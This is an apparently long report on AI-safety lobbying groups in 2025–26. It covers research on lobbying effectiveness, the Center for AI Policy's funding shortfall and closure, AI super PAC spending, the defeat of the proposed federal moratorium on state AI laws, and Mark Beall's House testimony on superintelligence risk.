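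The best-known study of whether lobbyists with more resources are more successful, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), found that differences in resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists used lobbying reports to draw a random sample of 98 issues on which lobbyists were working around the turn of the century, so that they wouldn't study only famous battles. They then interviewed people on each side and tracked what the government did over about four years. Policy didn't change in roughly 60 per cent of cases.

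Rich organisations seldom fight alone against poor ones. A company often has a charity or a government agency on its side and another company against it. For instance, retired national security officials backed ARI's campaign for the GAIN AI Act, while Nvidia had competitors and customers with interests of their own. The two sides' resources can therefore be much closer than the budgets of any two organisations suggest.

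Baumgartner and his co-authors also argue that existing policy reflects earlier struggles for power. This is less comforting for the extinction-risk groups, because in 2025 federal law put almost no limits on the development of advanced AI. A company that wanted to avoid audits or a ban only needed Congress to do nothing, as it usually does, while the groups needed it to pass a law. In the dispute over state AI laws, however, the companies wanted a new federal law and the groups could win by stopping it.

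The study covers only issues that somebody was already paying lobbyists to work on. If money keeps an idea from being taken seriously, the idea may never appear in such a sample. A federal ban on superintelligence was nearly such an idea in early 2025, when even the advocates at CAIP thought it unwise to mention one.

Other research suggests that companies can have good reasons to spend heavily on lobbying even if each dollar does very little. In a 2016 paper on energy legislation from 2007 and 2008, Karam Kang estimated that lobbying had a measurable but very small effect on whether a policy became law. She found that it was still profitable on average because the policies were worth so much to the companies. AI developers with hundreds of billions of dollars invested could reason in the same way.

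The advocates, who think that everyone's life is at stake, would consider Encode's $50,000 well spent if it made a catastrophe even slightly less likely. But an effect that small would be impossible to detect in a handful of bills, so donors in 2025 had to decide which groups to keep funding without knowing whether their lobbying had any such effect.

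## Funding shortages and the closure of the Center for AI Policy

CAIP was one of the groups that donors stopped funding. It reached its full staff of ten in January 2025, warned in May that it had about a month's money left, and stopped most of its work in June. Its director and a former employee wrote at length about what happened, so CAIP's finances are better documented than those of most small lobbying groups.

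### Five months from full staff to closure

CAIP's founders had worried about money from the beginning. In *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, they named private donors and the grant programme Lightspeed Grants as their first backers, and described the group as "funding constrained".

By 2024 hiring was harder than fundraising. Green-Lowe recalls that several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. He spent about 80 hours recruiting each employee, compared with about one hour raising the money for that person's annual salary. He hired suitable candidates as quickly as he could find them, and thought the team was modest in size for the money available.

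Then CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, gave CAIP nothing in 2025. Green-Lowe also asked Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI, and they gave nothing either. Nobody offered him a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Funders told him that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that third parties had told them CAIP was not worth funding.

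Green-Lowe appealed to the public for money on 7 May. CAIP needed $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month, and had about $150,000 in the bank. Without new funding, it would lay off the whole team at the end of May. There was little besides salaries to cut, because events, office space and administration together took only about 7 per cent of the budget. Salaries were already below the market rate, and when he had tried offering less in 2024, the applicants tended to have "serious and obvious problems".

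His most promising remaining funders would probably pay too late. FLI would not announce its grants until June, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, would probably not pay until September or October. SFF had also said that it would limit its funding for 501(c)(4) groups like CAIP. A private donor had promised money to a charity that CAIP was setting up, but the tax authorities had not yet approved the charity.

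The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) stopped most active operations in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff, according to a notice on its donation page. It kept a small reserve to review important federal bills confidentially and support a network of volunteers. It said it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000, to restart. CAIP was therefore dormant rather than dissolved, but it had lost nearly everyone who met with congressional offices. It had planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn.

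### CAIP's own mistakes

In September 2025 a former CAIP employee published a post-mortem that considered three explanations for the group's closure: CAIP had not been very effective, funders demanded too much of advocacy groups, and the funding system favoured research. The writer thought the truth was probably some mixture of the three.

Several people told the writer that CAIP's worst mistake was hiring too quickly. Some employees were in jobs that didn't suit them, and the team lacked important skills, including technical expertise. A reorganisation helped, but some people remained in the wrong roles. Green-Lowe has pointed out that a group with six months' money and one or two posts to fill can't justify spending dozens of hours improving its general hiring process. That is a fair defence of imperfect recruitment, but it doesn't justify hiring so many people.

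A smaller team might also have kept CAIP open longer. If it had spent half as much from January onwards, with the same income, it would have saved about $270,000 more by early May, and its reserves would have lasted until about mid-November. It could then have waited for decisions from both FLI and SFF, although both might have declined to help.

The staff also disagreed about how to pursue CAIP's mission, and two members of the founding team left early. One was Thomas Larsen, CAIP's first chief executive, who left in spring 2024. CAIP's director told readers of his appeal that Larsen had found political change harder than expected, thought the group was too weak to succeed before superintelligence arrived, and preferred research and forecasting. The director later said that Larsen's reasons were mostly private and that funders had given them too much weight. But any donor would want to know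 about at least one of those reasons, Larsen's judgement of CAIP's chances.

Larsen's departure doesn't explain the timing very well, because donors apparently remained generous for the rest of 2024. His doubts may have spread slowly, or mattered only when donors were deciding whether to give again.

While preparing the post-mortem, its writer came to put more of the blame on CAIP. People who knew the funders said CAIP's particular shortcomings had mattered more than any general hostility to advocacy. None of them thought CAIP had done more harm than good. Their names and detailed reasons are private, so an outsider can't tell whether they had seen poor work themselves or only heard about it from each other.

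### Polarisation, bad laws and crowded offices

Some funders feared that even competent lobbying could do harm. If AI safety became one party's cause, the other might oppose it for that reason alone. Congress might also pass a badly designed law and leave it in place for decades.

CAIP had tried to avoid polarisation by cultivating offices in both parties. The post-mortem also argued that AI would become a political issue whether or not safety groups lobbied, so the question was whether careful advocates would reduce polarisation or worsen it. Within a few months, super PACs began spending heavily on AI in both parties. This supports the claim that AI would become a political issue anyway, but it doesn't show that CAIP would have reduced polarisation.

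On the risk of passing a bad law, the writer noted that Congress fully repeals fewer than one law per two-year term on average. A bill could address this with an expiry date or a requirement that Congress renew it. The writer wanted critics to identify dangerous provisions in actual proposals instead of objecting to legislation in general. Green-Lowe had cited the same durability as a reason to lobby Congress, since a president can cancel a predecessor's order in a day. Both sides agreed that a federal law would last, but they disagreed about whether advocates knew enough to write a good one.

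Funders also worried that a weak group would use up the limited time that staffers had for the whole movement. The writer doubted that AI safety groups competed for staffers' time, and thought that one interesting meeting made an office more willing to hold another. Representative Foster later attended other AI safety events, which fits this view, but an aide who sits through a poor presentation may well refuse the next invitation on the subject.

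One major donor tried to estimate how much good a group's preferred laws would do if they passed, and how close they had come to passing. CAIP's director replied that the laws CAIP wanted were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do much more good. On the donor's measure, a law that would do 50 times as much good as another but was one-hundredth as likely to pass would score half as high. CAIP could offer little evidence of its model bill's benefits or its chance of passing, because the bill had never reached a vote.

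### Researchers judging lobbyists

The post-mortem's third explanation was that career researchers ran the funding system and naturally favoured research. More than ten fellowships trained people for AI safety research, but none trained them to go directly into advocacy. CAIP's director estimated that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, though the post-mortem called five more realistic.

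The director also reviewed the public profiles of staff at five large funders. He found one person with definite experience of political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience. He counted each borderline case as half an advocate and each person with a little experience as 15 per cent of one, for a total of five advocates. Using the same method, he counted 19 researchers, almost four for each advocate.

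He devised the weights himself, but his unweighted count also showed an imbalance, with 15 people from mainly research backgrounds and only one clear advocate. He admitted that funders also consulted outside political experts, though he thought some were too junior. By his account, Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after its final decision not to fund CAIP, and Longview advertised for an AI policy expert in June.

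Similar backgrounds don't prove that funders were biased. A former researcher might turn down a lobbying group for good reasons, and several funders did support other advocates. Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to ARI, the only grant to such a group that the post-mortem's writer found in its public records. Open Philanthropy also lists $2.32 million to Global Shield, under risks from advanced AI, for advocacy on global catastrophic risks. That sum would have funded CAIP for almost a year and a half.

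A few readers suspected that funders with financial or personal ties to AI companies would avoid paying for lobbying against those companies. The post-mortem calls this doubtful and says it is more likely that some funders simply trusted the companies to behave responsibly. Tallinn's case weakens the suspicion, because he invested early in Anthropic and still funded groups that wanted to slow AI down, including CAIP.

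CAIP's loss of funding in 2025 was probably due more to its worsened reputation and funders' new caution about politics than to their bias towards research, since the same kind of people had presumably been making the decisions in 2024. Some funders had lost faith in politics, and SFF had announced its limit on 501(c)(4) grants. A government relations professional who commented on the appeal also mentioned press coverage that linked AI safety groups to their donors, which might have frightened wealthy people away. The preference for research made CAIP vulnerable because few other donors could replace those who left.

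### The estimate of $20 million a year

The post-mortem roughly estimates how much AI safety funding went to direct advocacy, the kind of lobbying that 501(c)(4) groups do. Publicly listed grants suggested a share of less than 2 per cent. Because many grants are never published, the post-mortem allows for a higher share, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1 to 15 per cent. Someone familiar with the field suggested 2.5 per cent as a best guess.

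The writer put total spending on AI safety at about $800 million a year, 2.5 per cent of which is $20 million. But the total was also a guess, between $400 million and $2 billion. One per cent of the lowest total is $4 million, and 15 per cent of the highest is $300 million.

CAIP's budget came to $160,000 per employee. At that rate, $20 million would pay for 125 people and $300 million for nearly 1,900. The movement's main Washington groups were so small that the higher figure is very hard to believe, and the true one is probably much closer to $20 million. The estimate also leaves out much of the activity that reached Congress in other ways, such as MIRI's book and FLI's public statement. It suggests that lobbying received a small share, but does not justify much confidence in the figure of 2.5 per cent.

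The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) published grants offer a partial check. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends $34.33 million in grants, including $1.29 million (3.8 per cent) for the CAIS Action Fund and Encode, both 501(c)(4) groups. Adding $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, which promotes state legislation, raises the share to 4.9 per cent. The post-mortem praises SFF for taking advocacy seriously, so the average funder probably gave advocacy a smaller share.

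### Why many donors cannot give to a 501(c)(4)

Tax law makes lobbying groups more expensive to support than charities. A donor who pays 37 per cent tax on the top part of her income and itemises her deductions saves $3,700 in tax when she gives $10,000 to a 501(c)(3) charity. The same gift to CAIP costs her the full $10,000 because she can't deduct it.

Other money is even harder for 501(c)(4) groups to get. Donor-advised funds hold money for which donors have already taken a tax deduction, so they normally give it to charities. Many foundations and company matching schemes also exclude 501(c)(4) groups. The post-mortem estimates that such restrictions block about 38 per cent of American giving. A charity that funds too much lobbying can also lose its own tax status.

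CAIP had been trying to set up an affiliated charity for this reason, but a charity could not have paid for unlimited lobbying either. The tax rules left CAIP heavily dependent on a few rich individuals, whose views could change quickly. Encode and the CAIS Action Fund worked under the same rules and stayed open, so the rules alone can't have caused the closure.

### Who had money in 2025

CAIP's closure was not part of a wave. No other group among the nine is known to have closed or made large layoffs that year, and ControlAI began briefing American offices just as CAIP was stopping. Several groups were looking for money, however. The post-mortem gives their position in September, and the grants list from the Survival and Flourishing Fund adds some sums:

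| Group | Known support | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | Very large earlier gift from Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency founder | Little active fundraising |
| ARI | Large grant recommended by Open Philanthropy | Had a major backer |
| Encode | Fairly large grant from FLI; $516,000 from SFF | Still seeking money |
| CAIS Action Fund | $772,000 from SFF | Seeking money |
| MIRI | $215,000 from SFF, and a pledge to match up to $1.39 million | Needed other donors to claim the rest |
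| AIPN | None listed by SFF | Seeking money |
| PauseAI US | None listed by SFF | Seeking money |
| CAIP | None listed by SFF | Closed in June |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists most but not all of its grants, so a group missing from the list may still have received money. SFF had expected to give between $10 million and $20 million but recommended far more, which makes CAIP's timing look especially unlucky. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* lists suggestions for a further $15 million, including $840,000 for the CAIS Action Fund, more than SFF's original grant to that group. The evaluators evidently thought that at least one lobbying group could use more money well.

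The AI Policy Institute, the polling charity run by AIPN's director, received $1.64 million from SFF, about as much as CAIP's annual budget. MIRI's grant was similar in size but mostly conditional. Nate Soares was one of SFF's evaluators that year, but a separate panel, on which he isn't listed, recommended nearly all of MIRI's money.

According to a summary of its tax filing, PauseAI US raised $288,000 in 2024 and spent $249,000, less than a sixth of what CAIP needed for a year. Volunteers did much of its work, so it could survive more easily without a large backer but had few professional lobbyists.

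### Super PAC money arrives

About two months after CAIP stopped most of its work, investors and an OpenAI executive launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, as long as it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm that invests in AI, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. The network favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

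The network probably did not hold all of the $100 million in cash. Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026) reports commitments of over $125 million, but just over $70 million in cash at the start of 2026. The network's advertisements seldom focused on AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), the network planned to talk about popular subjects such as economic opportunity and immigration. The same article reports that Meta had set aside another $65 million for state elections.

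Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, followed a few months later with a goal of raising $50 million. Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First's affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, on 12 February. The gift equalled the post-mortem's estimate for all direct advocacy in a year. By 30 June the nonprofit had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million in July (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*).

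Anthropic barred the use of its $40 million in elections, Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in political donations from AI companies and their leaders before the 2026 elections. That figure includes Anthropic, so it covers money from both sides of the debate over regulation.

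The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and was running for Congress. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge found a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million in federal records. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

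The money spent against Bores would have kept CAIP open for five years. The comparison is a little unfair, since CAIP struggled to persuade donors to fund lobbying, while the donors opposing Bores wanted to win elections. But a congressional office deciding whether to support an audit bill in 2026 could expect the bill's opponents to spend millions against its member in a primary, and a half-hour meeting could not offset that threat. Public First's money reduced the threat somewhat, because a legislator who favoured regulation could hope for help.

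Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. It had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Two super PACs linked to the network put $4.8 million into the South Carolina Senate race, and their candidate lost. Stan reports that Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million. Brockman had backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

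Far more political money was available for AI safety in 2026 than when CAIP closed, although much of it came from an AI developer and it is unclear how much paid for lobbying Congress. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future planned to return for the 2028 elections. One of its main aims was still a national law to override the states.

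## The campaign against blocking state AI laws

Two attempts in Congress to override state AI laws failed in 2025. Groups warning of human extinction from AI opposed both, although the public debate was mostly about children, musicians and states' rights.

The groups cared about state laws because binding safety rules were making progress only in the states. No federal law required developers to guard against catastrophic risks. California's legislature passed such a requirement, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and California enacted SB 53 that September. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* describes SB 1047 as a likely inspiration for the push to block state laws. It also notes that companies typically comply with the strictest rules that apply to them, so one large state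 can affect how a company behaves everywhere.

Preemption normally replaces state rules with national ones. The 2025 proposal contained no national rules, so its ten-year block could have left developers without binding safety requirements until 2035.

### Two attempts and an executive order

| Date | Event | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | House passes the budget bill, including a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | 215–214, on the whole bill |
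| 29 June | Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agree on a five-year version | None |
| 1 July | Senate removes the moratorium | 99–1 |
| November | Trump and House Republicans try to revive preemption, possibly through the NDAA | None |
| December | Congress passes the NDAA without it | No separate vote |
| 11 December | Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | None needed |

The House vote is a poor measure of support for the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the 940-page bill and said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

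In the Senate, the moratorium had to qualify as a budget matter under the Byrd Rule. Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied it to $500 million in new grants from a federal broadband programme. A state that took any of the new money and kept enforcing its AI laws would also risk its share of the programme's existing $42.5 billion.

This version threatened the groups' favourite laws less than one might expect. New York's broadband money was equivalent to 0.3 per cent of its state budget, according to Obsolete, compared with 22 per cent for Montana. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, written days before the vote, suggested that California and New York, the two states with prominent frontier safety bills, might give up the new money and keep regulating. But a later governor could have accepted the grants and bound the state for years, so advocates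 had good reason to keep opposing it.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it. The Congressional Record (2025) lists the vote as roll call 363 and dates it 30 June because the overnight sitting began that day.

But the opposition was much weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz's deal with Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had just collapsed, and he proposed removing the moratorium by voice vote, which would have spared his colleagues from recording a position. Blackburn asked for a roll call, and Cruz then voted to remove his own provision. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, which supported the moratorium, attributes the result to an agreement to drop the issue for the sake of the larger bill. A united Democratic party needed four Republicans for a majority, and the real contest was over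 those four votes.

### Letters, petitions and a former Senate aide

The part played by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is the best documented. MacKenzie reports in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* that ARI helped organise one coalition of more than 130 advocacy groups and another of 260 state legislators, and helped gather over 25,000 petitions from voters. On 26 June it held a press conference with Republican state lawmakers. ARI counted 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent among the legislators who signed its letter. That balance was valuable because the undecided senators were Republicans, many of whom had been told that only liberal states wanted to regulate AI.

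Jason Van Beek, a lobbyist for FLI, had spent two decades as a senior Senate aide after working on the 2004 campaign of John Thune, who was majority leader by 2025. Van Beek told Obsolete that he had expected the Byrd Rule to keep the moratorium out of the bill and was "shocked" when the Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the rule, initially allowed it. Most of the campaign therefore took place in a few weeks.

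Encode lobbied the Senate, and PauseAI US's volunteers phoned Congress. AIPN's Mark Beall later described the final night to Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* but did not say what his group had done. The CAIS Action Fund does not appear in the most detailed accounts of the fight, so its role, if any, is unknown.

Other opponents organised separately. Civil rights, consumer and other groups sent all senators a letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The coalition had more than 140 organisations, according to Obsolete. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also objected, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee release from Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat.

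The moratorium's supporters had more money than its opponents, and they had allies in the White House. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) calls the moratorium a top priority for Microsoft and Meta and names Trump's advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios among its backers. A group funded by Meta said it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements. The industry was divided, however, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument".

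Cantwell's office made the clearest use of the groups' work. On 30 June it published the Senate Commerce Committee document *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, which quoted the coalition of 130 groups first and ARI soon after. This is a documented response, but Cantwell had been attacking the moratorium for weeks, so the groups gave her useful material for an argument she was already making.

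### How Blackburn's deal fell apart

Blackburn had been the most vocal Republican critic of the moratorium, so her agreement with Cruz on Sunday 29 June looked decisive. It cut the ban to five years and ostensibly exempted laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. Tennessee has a likeness law, the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations. Blackburn also hoped Cruz would help advance her child safety bill, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

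At 9:55 that evening, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group outside the nine, published *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), an analysis of the new text. They pointed out that the text protected the listed laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A comma before the phrase suggested that this condition covered every item in the list, though one could argue that it applied only to the last, court-made common law. A law written to stop AI imitations of singers burdens AI almost exclusively, so if the condition covered every item, the deal failed to protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save.

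The next day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) issued a statement that referred readers to LawAI's analysis and offered journalists interviews with bereaved parents who opposed the moratorium. Transformer reports that several advocacy groups took the analysis to the Senate leadership.

A much louder campaign began that morning on the right. Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump, spent hours attacking the deal on Bannon's programme, *War Room*. Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that Bannon phoned Blackburn and promised her his audience's support. Davis urged the White House to stay out of it. He claimed that 3,000 people contacted their senators a total of 9,000 times, compared with PauseAI US's count of some 500 calls.

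Blackburn announced at about 8 p.m. that she was abandoning the deal. An hour later she filed an amendment to remove the moratorium, with Cantwell as cosponsor. Her vote brought the known opposition to 50, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, gave it a majority. Trump never made the statement the moratorium's supporters had hoped for, and at around 4 a.m. the remaining Republicans gave up.

Van Beek told Nguyen that events had "basically" gone the way Bannon and Davis described. Lobbyists seldom credit others for a victory, so this is fairly strong evidence that the two men mattered. Blackburn's office, however, disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. She may have had good reason to deny it, since a senator would not want to seem controlled by a podcast host, but Bannon and Davis's claims were just as self-serving.

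Their pressure may have drawn on LawAI's analysis. Davis told Bannon on Monday morning that the compromise was "actually worse than the original", about ten hours after LawAI explained how the new condition could remove protection from some laws. He might have read the analysis, heard the point from someone else or worked it out himself.

### Children, artists and one mention of Skynet

The reasons that legislators gave had very little to do with extinction. Five members of Congress figured prominently in the opposition and explained themselves publicly:

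| Legislator | Main reasons given | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Blackburn | Children, artists and conservatives need state protection until Congress acts | Not mentioned |
| Senator Cantwell | State laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars; broadband money | Not mentioned |
| Senator Ed Markey, Democrat | Children and local communities against "Big Tech billionaires" | Not mentioned |
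| Senator Josh Hawley, Republican | States should be free to try different rules; people's liberties | Not mentioned |
| Representative Greene | States' rights | Mentioned "skynet" |

Greene said she would not vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines", in a sentence about destroying federalism. Skynet is the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, so this counts as a mention of catastrophic risk. None of the four senators raised that risk in these statements.

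Five people are a small sample, and another member may have mentioned the risk elsewhere. But reports on the wider Republican opposition give similar reasons. Axios (2025) reported that Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and worried about broadband grants. The Markup (2025) listed concerns about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Senator Marsha Blackburn promised to protect "Tennessee creators and precious children" in her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025).

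The advocates mostly chose the same arguments. ARI's president, Brad Carson, explained the defeat by pointing to laws on children's safety, artists, consumers and transparency. This was sensible lobbying, since a senator was more likely to break with her party over a law her constituents knew about. But winning her vote this way did not make her any more worried about superintelligence.

Even Cruz did not blame the AI safety groups. In his speech withdrawing the deal, he attacked "outside interests" and named China, Californian politicians and the head of a teachers' union, among others. But he was choosing targets unpopular with Republicans, so the omission is only slight evidence that the groups had little effect on him.

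### Whether the moratorium would have failed anyway

The original ten-year moratorium was in trouble largely for reasons other than the extinction-risk groups' lobbying. Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly asked Thune to remove it, and Transformer named three other Republican senators who were unhappy with it. Four Republican defections would have been enough to remove it, and the Texas Tribune (2025) reported that most Democrats already appeared to support doing so. Governors and attorneys general would have objected even without ARI, because they had their own powers to defend.

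The provision also faced opposition in the House. Tech Oversight Project (2025) quoted Greene calling it a "poison pill" and saying she would vote against the whole bill because of it when the bill returned from the Senate. The House had first passed the bill by a single vote, so leaders could not easily ignore her.

The groups have a better case for having influenced the outcome in the last two days, when the five-year deal briefly gave the moratorium enough support. Someone had to show quickly that the deal's exemptions might not work. LawAI did so on the night the text appeared, and ARI already had a coalition that could repeat the point to senators the next morning. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) also describes groups seizing on the loophole before Blackburn backed out.

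Another lawyer might have found what LawAI found in the clause in time. Cantwell had worked with the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee, whose offices could have analyzed the clause themselves, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, also rejected the deal. Still, the Senate voted about 30 hours after LawAI published, which left little time for a slower response. The groups probably made the moratorium's defeat more likely, but there is no good evidence that it would have passed without them.

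Transformer concluded that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without Encode, ARI, LawAI and others, but that the result was more a victory for opponents of big technology companies than for AI safety. She had accepted the moratorium when she thought it spared laws protecting children and artists. Transformer thought a moratorium covering only laws on extreme risks, such as SB 1047, would probably have passed.

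That is a guess, though the industry had suggested something similar. TechNet, a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, had asked for a moratorium specifically on state laws about developing frontier models. Such a ban would have blocked the laws the extinction-risk groups most wanted, but most of their allies would have lost little. Congress considered a much broader ban, which was fortunate for the groups.

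### The defence bill and after

In November, House Republicans discussed adding a new moratorium to the NDAA. According to AIP's science policy newsletter *The Week of Nov 24, 2025* (2025), Trump called for "one federal standard instead of a patchwork of 50 state regulatory regimes", and news reports said he had drafted an executive order on the subject.

The Future of Life Institute asked its readers to write to Congress and made its case in *TIME*, where its head of US policy, Michael Kleinman, called an exemption for AI companies "corporate welfare". It told its readers that Americans rejected preemption by three to one. Its list of what states needed to address began with job loss and harm to children, and put loss of control last. Many of its subscribers presumably cared about superintelligence already, so the order suggests how thoroughly the groups had adopted the coalition's language.

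Congressional leaders left preemption out of the final defence bill. The groups' part in this second success is even harder to judge, because there was no vote on preemption and no senator publicly changed position as Blackburn had. The lopsided vote in the summer may have helped them most, since it made preemption look far less popular among senators than it probably was.

Trump signed his executive order on 11 December. An order cannot repeal state laws, so he told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. The order again put some of the states' broadband money at risk. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws except those on child safety. That exemption would remove the objection that had done most to defeat the moratorium, but it would not address concerns about catastrophic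 risk.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill closer to the ban Transformer had imagined. It would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. ARI helped to organise another letter, which 203 state legislators from 42 states signed, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Senator Michael Moore's office. That was 57 fewer than had signed the 2025 letter, and this time a Democrat had co-written the proposal.

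## Advocates at congressional hearings

On 25 June 2025, five days before the Senate's overnight sitting on the moratorium, AIPN's president of government affairs, Mark Beall, testified at a House hearing about competition with China. He told members that people might lose control of superintelligence. His testimony gave AIPN a more public role in Congress than its private dinners could.

### How witnesses are chosen

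Nobody has a right to testify. Committee staff look for suitable people and often interview them before the chair sends a formal letter of invitation, according to Davis's *House Committee Hearings* (2007). The minority party usually negotiates informally for the witnesses it wants. If the chair refuses, the minority can demand at least one day of testimony from people it selects. Members rarely invoke this rule because the majority normally agrees to invite minority witnesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025). Some committees give the minority a third of the witness places, and others give it one on each panel, according to a guide by the House Rules Committee Democrats (2011).

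An advocacy group that wants to testify has to convince one party's staff that its testimony would be useful, and the chair can still refuse. A hearing has only a few places for witnesses, and the chair has to answer for who fills them, whereas an aide can meet a hundred groups in a year without anyone outside the office knowing. Staff could have agreed to many of CAIP's 406 meetings out of politeness, but a chair is unlikely to invite a witness for that reason.

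Political scientists also treat invitations as evidence of whom committees want to hear. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You compiled records of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. Government officials made up 25 per cent of the witnesses, corporations 9 per cent and nonprofits just under 8 per cent. Committees turned more to officials, think tanks and universities when exploring a subject, and more to unions, trade associations and membership groups when considering a specific bill.

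But an invitation doesn't mean that the committee agrees with the witness. Committees sometimes invite one person to refute another, or choose someone because of a previous job, which makes it harder to say what Beall's invitation meant.

### What Beall asked for

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) announced its witnesses a week ahead in *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025). Beall was to appear with Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Either of the usual methods of dividing witnesses between the parties would have given the Democrats one of the three, but the committee did not say which party had proposed whom.

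No public evidence shows how Beall came to be invited. AIPN was lobbying Congress at the time, partly through a firm that employed a former Republican congressman, so someone may have suggested him to the committee. His background also made him an obvious candidate without any lobbying. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the hearing, introduced him as a founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI who had earlier helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

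In his written testimony, Beall (2025) argued that the United States was in two races with China: a familiar race for commercial and military advantage, which America could win, and a race to superintelligence, which "cannot be won – only survived". He wanted the government to protect American technology from the Chinese military and to promote American AI at home and abroad, partly through deregulation. He also wanted it to prepare for superintelligence by considering a narrow dialogue with China, which might lead to a treaty if the two countries could find adequate ways to verify compliance.

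MIRI and ControlAI would have welcomed the treaty but not the call for "deregulation and acceleration". Beall could make both arguments because he treated superintelligence as a danger separate from the AI he wanted soldiers and companies to adopt. But the same companies are working on both kinds of AI, often with the same models and chips, so a policy that speeds up commercial AI may also bring superintelligence closer.

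Beall was more cautious when he spoke. He did not say "existential", a word he had used three times in his written testimony, and he mentioned a discussion of "superintelligence guardrails" instead of the possible treaty. He also assured the committee that he wasn't suggesting "Facebook friend requests" to China. But he asked for a classified programme to test AI systems for loss of control and for use as weapons, which he had not requested in writing and which Congress could create without China's agreement.

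He was more specific when answering questions. He wanted Congress to stop Chinese customers from using restricted chips through cloud services, and to decide when an AI model becomes too dangerous for its developer to publish openly. Asked for a red line, he said danger would begin with a system that could build its own successors.

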